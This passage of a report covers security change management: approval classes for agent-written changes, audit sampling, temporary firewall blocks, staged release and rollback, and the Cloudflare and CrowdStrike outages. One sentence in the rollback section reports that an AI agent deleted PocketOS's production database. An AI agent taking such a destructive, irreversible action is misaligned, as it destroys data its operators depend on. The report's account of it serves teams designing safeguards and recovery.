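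| Minor package update in an internal reporting tool without customer data | Staff who read the reports | High: the old version still works | Good: compare the reports before and after | Automatic, with audits |
| New exclusion in an existing rule | Every attack that fits the exclusion | Low: an intruder may already have acted | Weak: few tests cover what it hides | One owner |
| Search-box fix | Customers' passwords | Low: a leak is permanent | Fair: the known attack is easy to test, other routes less so | One owner |
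| Rule that blocks incoming email | Everyone in the company | Partial: staff get the messages late | Fair: replay past email | Two people |

A change's class depends on both where it will run and what it does. The same package update would need an owner's approval in the public shop, where a fault could stop sales and restoring the old version could expose customers to the original flaw. An alerting rule would also need a stricter class if it triggered an automatic response. Repository settings can enforce these classes, as long as the agent can't edit the list that defines them.

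Changes that merge automatically still need checking, but a random sample can be enough. If auditors read 300 of them and find no bad ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of bad changes is below 1 per cent. That assumes they notice every fault. If they notice only 70 per cent, the limit rises to about 1.4 per cent. Reading 60 changes would take a fifth of the time, but if auditors found no bad ones, the limit would be about 5 per cent, even if they noticed every fault.

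Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 pull requests qualify for automatic merging, 900 need one reviewer and 100 need two:

```
audit of 300 changes          100 hours
900 changes, one reviewer     300 hours
100 changes, two reviewers     67 hours
total                         467 hours
```

This saves 200 hours compared with reviewing everything once, the same as removing 600 duplicates would. The saving is modest because the audit takes up much of the time gained. The saving grows with volume, since auditing 10,000 automatic merges takes barely more than 300 samples to give the same assurance.

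Auditors may find a bad change days after it went live, so audits suit only changes whose harm is small and reversible. When auditors find one, the team should suspend automatic merging for that class of change and check similar changes by the same agent. Oliveira sensibly advises companies to expand an agent's use when the results show less exposure to high-risk flaws without unacceptable breakage, and not just because the agent can produce more changes.

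### Blocking an attack while the fix waits

When a fix is urgent, a team can block the attack first and test the permanent fix afterwards, so it doesn't have to rush the review or stay exposed for days. Goldman's suggestions include restricting access to the vulnerable page, switching off the affected feature and adding a narrow rule to a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the program.

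The crudest firewall rule for the search box would reject every search that contains an apostrophe. It would stop the malicious search, but it would also block customers looking for `Levi's`. A narrower rule that rejects searches containing `UNION SELECT` would let those customers through, but in many databases an attacker could get past it by writing `UNION/**/SELECT`, because the database treats the comment between the words as a space. Switching off the search box would stop both versions of the attack but lose some sales. Goldman therefore advises teams to test a temporary block against the known attack and its variants, and to check that legitimate use still works.

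A temporary block can do as much damage as any other blocking rule, but waiting for two approvals could defeat its purpose. Goldman recommends deciding who can impose one before an emergency. A company could let the engineer on duty restrict certain pages without further approval, as long as the block expires after a few days and a second person reviews it the next morning. He would use this procedure as soon as there is reliable evidence of an exploitable flaw, such as a notice from the software's maker, without waiting for a public attack.

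He also proposes separately measuring how long a company takes to protect itself and how long it takes to install the permanent fix. Suppose two companies each take four days to test and deploy a patch, but the first blocks the attack after four hours. The usual measure, time to patch, is the same for both, although the second was exposed for 24 times as long. Both measures matter because a team that feels safe behind a temporary block may delay the permanent fix, and the next variant of the attack may get past the block.

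## Staged release and rollback

An approved change can still fail on live systems, because they hold data and settings that the tests didn't reproduce. A team can limit the damage by releasing the change to a few systems first and preparing a way to withdraw it. People often call any withdrawal a rollback, but withdrawal methods differ in speed and in whether they bring the vulnerability back.

### Four ways to withdraw a change

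Suppose the shop deploys the broken `'%?%'` version of the search-box fix, and every search fails. The team could respond in four ways:

| Response | What the team does | What it needs beforehand | Search box afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert the commit | Adds a commit that restores the old lines, then builds, tests and deploys the result | A working build and deployment process | Works, but vulnerable |
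| Roll back running systems | Redeploys the last version known to work | A stored copy that can still read the current data | Works, but vulnerable |
| Switch the feature off | Changes a setting that disables search | A tested switch | Unavailable, but safe |
| Ship a further fix | Corrects the query and deploys a new version | A correct diagnosis and time to test | Works and is safe |

Reverting a commit changes the repository, but the servers keep running the faulty version until the next deployment. If building, testing and deploying take 25 minutes, customers see errors for another 25 minutes. Rolling back to an older version is faster because that version is already built. But the faulty commit stays in the repository, so the next routine deployment will bring the fault back unless someone also reverts the commit.

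A switch can disable a single feature or rule in seconds, but someone has to build and test it in advance. A further fix leaves the search box working and safe, but it usually takes the longest, and a team in a hurry may make a second mistake.

The same responses apply to detection rules. A team that keeps its rules in Git can redeploy the previous version. An analyst who edits a rule in Sentinel's wizard should export it first, since there may be no other copy of the old query.

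Whichever response the team prefers, it should decide before the release who can use it and what measurement will trigger it. A made-up plan for the search-box fix could look like this:

```
last good version   build 511, redeployed in a test on Monday
switch              search_enabled = false, tested on Monday
trigger             more than 2% of searches fail for 5 minutes
who decides         M. Osei; at night, the engineer on duty
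first action        switch search off, then find the cause
```

If the rollback plan doesn't set a numeric error threshold, people may spend the first half hour arguing about whether the errors are normal. An opinion article in TechRadar by Mondoo's co-founder recommends writing the rollback instructions before an agent makes a change, and keeping a time-stamped record of each command and of the system's state before and after. Responders can then see what changed without relying on the agent's explanation.

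### From logging to blocking

A new detection rule can go live in steps, each of which lets it do more:

| Stage | What a match does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Log-only | Adds an entry to a log | The rule catches a staged attack, analysts could handle the expected number of alerts, and processor use stays normal |
| Alerting | Notifies an analyst | Analysts have judged a fair sample of alerts and corrected the main causes of false ones |
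| Blocking for a small group | Stops the activity for, say, the security team | Nobody in the group loses legitimate work, and someone has tested the switch |
| Blocking for everyone | Stops the activity everywhere | – |

Many rules should only send alerts. Before a rule starts blocking, its owner should decide how many mistakes the company can accept. Suppose a company receives 100,000 harmless emails a day and can accept one wrongly blocked email a day. If a log-only test finds no false matches in *n* harmless emails, the true rate could still be about 3/*n*, so the test needs 300,000 emails, or three days. To limit mistakes to one every 30 days, it would need 9 million emails, or 90 days. Few teams can wait that long for a rule against a current attack. A quicker safeguard is to quarantine matching emails instead of deleting them, so that staff can release any the rule caught by mistake.

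Editing a rule can invalidate the results of earlier stages. If the edit makes the rule broader, the rule should go back to log-only mode. A new exclusion can't cause additional false matches, but it can make the rule miss an attack, so the team should repeat the staged attack before releasing the edited rule.

### Cloudflare's log-only rule

Outages at two security companies, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, show how releases and rollbacks can go wrong. The details come mainly from the companies' own post-mortems, which don't describe any of the faulty changes as AI-written.

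Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. On 2 July 2019, it released a new firewall rule in "simulate" mode, its name for log-only. The rule blocked nothing, but it overloaded the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's entire network. Visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages, and the company lost about 80 per cent of its traffic. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, traces the overload to one part of the rule's text-matching pattern:

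```
.*.*=.*
```

Each `.*` stands for any text of any length, so the pattern matches text that contains an equals sign. The program may try many ways of dividing the text before the sign between the first two `.*`s. It needs 23 steps to match `x=x`, but 555 when 20 x's follow the equals sign. The published step counts fit the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15, where *n* is the number of x's after the sign. That formula gives about a million steps for 1,000 x's.

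The engineers had followed the release procedure. A colleague had approved the pull request, and the automated tests had passed. Those tests sent the firewall many harmless and malicious requests to check which ones it blocked, but they didn't measure processor use. Timing the tests wouldn't have exposed the fault, because they took no longer than before. A protection against patterns that use too much processor time would have helped, but someone had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier.

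Cloudflare normally released software first to its own employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test locations with mixed traffic, and finally to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to attacks, and a new rule typically reached every machine within about two seconds. This rule wasn't urgent, but the procedure let it skip the stages too.

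A log-only rule does not act on its matches, but running it still uses processor time. It therefore needs a staged release too, with a limit on that time.

Withdrawing the rule was also slow. The written rollback plan required two complete builds of the firewall's rules, so the team decided to switch off the whole firewall worldwide. But the outage had disabled the login service that staff needed to reach the switch, and some engineers had lost their access because they rarely used the control panel. The team proposed the switch-off at 14:02 and carried it out at 14:07. Traffic was back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the release.

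### Releasing a fix in stages

Releasing a fix to a few machines first limits the damage if it's faulty, but the group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a fix crashes 0.5 per cent of machines, and the team chooses its test machines at random. The chance of seeing at least one crash is:

```
100 machines:  1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 per cent
600 machines:  1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 95 per cent
```

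A clean result on 100 machines is therefore weak evidence, because the team would miss this fault more often than find it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects a share *p* of machines, a team needs to test the fix on about 3/*p* machines. For a fault that affects 1 machine in 10,000, that is 30,000 machines. A company with 10,000 machines can't run such a test, although it would expect only about one crash if it released the fix everywhere.

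The same calculation applies to requests to a website. If a faulty fix breaks only searches that contain an apostrophe, and 1 search in 500 contains one, the team needs about 1,500 searches to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem.

When machines crash after a fix is released, the team still has to work out whether the fix is responsible. Suppose 1 per cent of machines crash on an ordinary day, and the fix raises that to 1.5 per cent. Among 600 machines, the team would expect nine crashes instead of six, but even without the fix, chance would produce nine or more about 15 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 machines, the increase from about 100 crashes to 150 would be hard to miss. Comparing updated machines with similar ones still running the old version also helps, because a busy day or a network problem will affect both groups.

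The calculation fails if the test machines differ from the rest. For example, employees' laptops may all run a recent version of Windows, while a fault affects only an older version that some customers use. Testing more of these laptops wouldn't reveal the fault, but adding ten older machines might. The length of the test matters too, since a fault in month-end payroll won't appear in two days.

Each delay in rolling out a security fix leaves the remaining machines vulnerable. If a company updates 100 of its 10,000 servers, waits four hours, updates another 500 and waits 20 hours, 94 per cent of its servers stay vulnerable for the whole day. When attackers are already using the flaw, the team can shorten the waits and put a temporary block in front of the remaining servers. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare decided to release firewall rules in stages but kept the option of an immediate worldwide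 release for active attacks.

Software can manage the stages automatically. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a system for software releases in which each team defines which measurements count as success or failure, how the release should widen and what to do if it fails. The system checks the measurements before each step and starts a rollback if they are bad. Teams can choose a low tolerance for errors if they accept some needless rollbacks.

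### CrowdStrike's crashed machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. The company updated the sensor's code in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out smaller files specifying which behaviour the sensor should look for, but did not release these in the same stages.

On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows machines around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the sensor expected 20 input fields, but the update supplied 21. The mismatch made the sensor read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows. A bug in the program that checked such files before release let this one through. CrowdStrike also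 trusted the file because the sensor feature behind it had passed a stress test in March, and four earlier files had worked.

The fault wasn't rare, so even a small first stage would probably have revealed it. If only half of the machines that received the file had crashed, there would still have been a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one crash among ten test machines.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Machines that came online after the withdrawal were safe. But some machines that had already crashed couldn't stay online long enough to download the corrected file, so CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers steps for repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced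 automated repair methods three days later. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

Withdrawing a bad update protects machines that haven't installed it yet, but doesn't necessarily repair machines that already have. A rollback test should therefore start with a machine on which the update has already failed. If the software can stop a computer from starting, the computer should store the last working version and be able to return to it without a network connection.

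CrowdStrike has since added release stages and given customers more control over when they receive these files. It also promised to test rollbacks. The root cause analysis, as quoted by The Stack, lists system crashes, sudden increases in false positives and performance problems as failures that staged release should contain. A faulty rule can flood analysts with false alerts even while every machine runs normally.

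### The switch that caused an outage

In December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its firewall inspected up to 128 kilobytes of each web request, and engineers began a gradual rollout of a 1-megabyte limit to protect more customers. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to switch it off.

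According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers then used a killswitch, a control that quickly disables a misbehaving rule, and followed the standard procedure for it. The rule they disabled had an "execute" action, which started a second set of rules. Nobody had ever used the killswitch on that kind of rule. The firewall correctly skipped the second set but then tried to read its results, which didn't exist. A bug that had been in the code for years turned this into an error, and affected websites returned error pages.

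The killswitch setting reached every server within seconds. Only an older version of Cloudflare's software contained the faulty code, but customers using both that version and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules accounted for about 28 per cent of its web traffic. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the setting.

Switching something off is a change and can fail like any other. A team should test its off switch on every kind of rule it might have to disable, and use it on a few servers first when there is time. There was time in this case because the testing tool wasn't harming anyone.

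After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare had decided to release its firewall rules in stages, but this setting went through another system that still updated everything at once. That system had also contributed to an outage of more than two hours on 18 November 2025, when a faulty automatic update to an AI bot-detection model disrupted the network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) attributes the fault to a change in database permissions. A company that adds stages to one release route therefore needs to check for other routes that bypass them, including the settings pages that people use in emergencies.

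In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare says most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic rollback. If a server receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one where possible. The company also created backup access to 18 important internal services and had more than 200 people practise using it, because security controls had again slowed engineers down during the 2025 outages.

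These improvements carry their own risks. Cloudflare (2026) traces a February outage to a change that automated the removal of customers' internet addresses from a service, a task staff had previously done by hand. The automation was part of the programme to make changes safer.

### What rollback can't undo

A rollback restores an earlier version of a program or rule, but it may not undo what the faulty version changed. Deleted data can be recovered only if a separate copy exists, as PocketOS learned when its agent deleted a production database. If a blocking rule quarantined legitimate emails, staff must find and release them after switching the rule off, and some will arrive too late to be useful. Accounts that a rule disabled may also stay locked.

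To make this cleanup possible, the system should log which rule version caused each automatic action. A team could then find and release every email that version 14 quarantined between 9 a.m. and noon, without releasing the real phishing that other rules caught.

Alerts that a faulty rule failed to raise are harder to recover, because nobody has a list of them. The team should correct the rule and run it over stored logs from the whole period when it was broken. Unlike a backtest before release, this search is meant to find real attacks that went unnoticed. Rajendran's AWS rule couldn't match anything for nine months, so a company that keeps logs for 90 days could search only the last third of that period. Any attack it found might be months old, so the team would have to investigate what the intruder had done since then.

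Some security fixes change data in ways the old program can't handle. Suppose a shop stores customers' passwords as plain text, and a fix replaces each one with a hash, a scrambled value that the shop can check a typed password against but can't turn back into the password. If the team then rolls back, the old program compares what customers type with the hashes and rejects every login. Keeping a copy of the plain-text passwords would make rollback possible but would also preserve the vulnerability.

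A safer approach uses two releases:

1. The first release can check both plain-text passwords and hashes, but doesn't convert anything.
2. The second release converts the passwords to hashes.

If the second release fails, the team can return to the first, which still accepts every customer's login. An agent that writes the whole fix in one pull request may miss the need for two releases. The project's tests could pass anyway, because they normally run the new version and don't switch back to the old one.

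### When rolling back reopens the hole

Rolling back a security fix brings back the flaw. Cloudflare faced a milder form of this problem in 2019, when it ended an outage by switching off its firewall. Customers went without the firewall for 45 minutes while engineers confirmed the cause and tested the repair, though the company's other protections kept working.

Automatic rollback can make the problem worse. Suppose the corrected search-box fix is working, but an unrelated network fault makes 3 per cent of searches fail. This triggers a rollback to the vulnerable version, although nobody has decided that the vulnerability is less harmful than the failed searches. For a serious flaw, the release system should automatically stop the release from widening and switch off the affected feature. A person can then decide whether to restore the old version.

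A team has several alternatives to an unprotected rollback:

| Option | In the search-box example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary block | Restore the old version behind a firewall rule that rejects the attack | A variant of the attack may get through |
| Isolation | Let only staff on the company network use search | Customers can't search |
| Narrower fix | Keep the corrected query but remove other changes from the same pull request | The team needs time to separate and test them |
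| Keep the faulty fix | Accept that some legitimate searches fail until a further fix is ready | Customers continue to see errors |

Isolation suits an internal reporting tool better than a public shop. A narrower fix is possible only when the essential part of the original fix works and the team can separate it from the rest. Small pull requests make that separation easier. If one pull request fixes 25 vulnerabilities and one of the fixes breaks the shop, rolling back the whole release reopens all 25.

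When the choice is between switching a feature off and restoring it without protection, a rough calculation can help. Suppose that an hour without search costs the shop $2,000 in sales, and a leak of customers' passwords would cost $1 million. Then:

```
break-even chance of a leak = 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2 per cent an hour
```

If the chance of a leak is higher than this break-even figure, the shop should keep search switched off. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely, but it rises sharply once the flaw is public and attackers can reach it from the internet. The break-even figure also counts only the shop's losses. Customers who reuse the leaked passwords elsewhere would suffer losses too, which is a reason to keep search off even when the chance of a leak is somewhat lower.

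If the team chooses a temporary block, it should test the old version and the block together on a separate system, then put the block in place before rolling back. Rolling back first would leave the old version exposed until the block is ready.

The vulnerability's record also has to change. In his SC Media column, Miggo's Itai Goldman distinguishes systems that are "unpatched and exposed" from those that are "unpatched and mitigated". After a rollback, a system is in the first state until an effective block moves it to the second. If the tracker still lists the flaw as fixed because the original pull request was merged, nobody may notice that the fix is no longer running. Reopening the record and giving it an owner makes a temporary block less likely to become permanent.

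### Failure rates for AI-assisted changes

The best-known figures on failed releases come from DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build and deliver software. DORA measures instability in two ways. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent follow-up fix. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident. DORA also measures how long teams take to recover from a failed deployment, but counts this as part of throughput, which is how many changes a team can deliver over time.

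DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but also with more instability. In DORA's 2024 study, it was associated with slower delivery and more instability. DORA suggests that teams had adapted to work faster, but their testing and release systems hadn't caught up.

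DORA's survey can't establish its claim that AI "increases" instability, because teams under pressure to release quickly may use more AI and also have more failures for other reasons. It also compares people and teams by how much they use AI, so it doesn't show whether an AI-written change is more likely to fail than a human-written one.

A more specific figure comes from a calculator in DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026). As InfoQ (2026) reports, the example assumes that the change fail rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent after a company adopts AI, adding $344,000 to the cost of downtime. Kodus' *DORA 2026* gives the other assumptions, which are 50 deployments a year before adoption and 56 after, four hours to recover from each failure, and a cost of $100,000 an hour:

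```
before:  50 × 5% × 4 hours × $100,000 = $1,000,000
after:   56 × 6% × 4 hours × $100,000 = $1,344,000
```

About $120,000 of the increase comes from deploying more often, and the rest from the higher fail rate. Halving the recovery time to two hours would cut the second total to $672,000, less than the company paid before it adopted AI. Reliable rollback could therefore more than offset the cost of a modest rise in failures, at least for failures whose harm ends when the system recovers.

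However, the rise from 5 to 6 per cent is an assumption, and DORA tells companies to replace the calculator's assumptions with figures that fit their own situation. Few companies could measure such a small change. To detect it reliably, a company would need about 8,000 deployments before adopting AI and another 8,000 afterwards. At 56 deployments a year, the second 8,000 alone would take more than 140 years.

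Companies that sell tools for measuring software teams have larger datasets. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes results from 2026 that show a 242.7 per cent increase in incidents per pull request and a 54 per cent increase in bugs per developer. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* says the data cover two years and about 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Over the same period, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3 per cent, so the rise in incidents could come from worse code, weaker review or both. The data don't link the incidents to AI-written changes.

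Another vendor, DX, reports a less dramatic pattern. Many organisations' change fail rates now move by about 3 percentage points in either direction, which is large given that the industry benchmark for the rate is 4 per cent. DX says AI has amplified these swings but didn't create them. Both companies sell products for managing the problems they describe, so their figures need independent confirmation.

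None of these figures covers security fixes or detection rules separately, and the standard measures would miss some of their worst failures. If a fix leaves the vulnerability open but breaks nothing, or a detection rule never fires, nobody intervenes, and the change counts as a success in the change fail rate. Teams can find some of these failures by repeating the original attack on a safe copy of the released system, and can record the results separately for AI-written and human-written changes.
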